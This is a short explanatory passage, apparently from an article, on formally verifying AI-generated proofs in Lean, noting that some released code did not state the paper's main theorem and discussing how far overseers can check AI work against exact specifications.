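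The same post examines 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed that it did. Checking the statement can itself be hard. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library.

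Overseers can use the same approach wherever they can state a requirement exactly, for example that a program never sends a password over the network. They cannot yet state a requirement such as "this plan is safe" that exactly. A program may be able to check some parts of the plan, but people would still have to judge whether those parts cover what matters.
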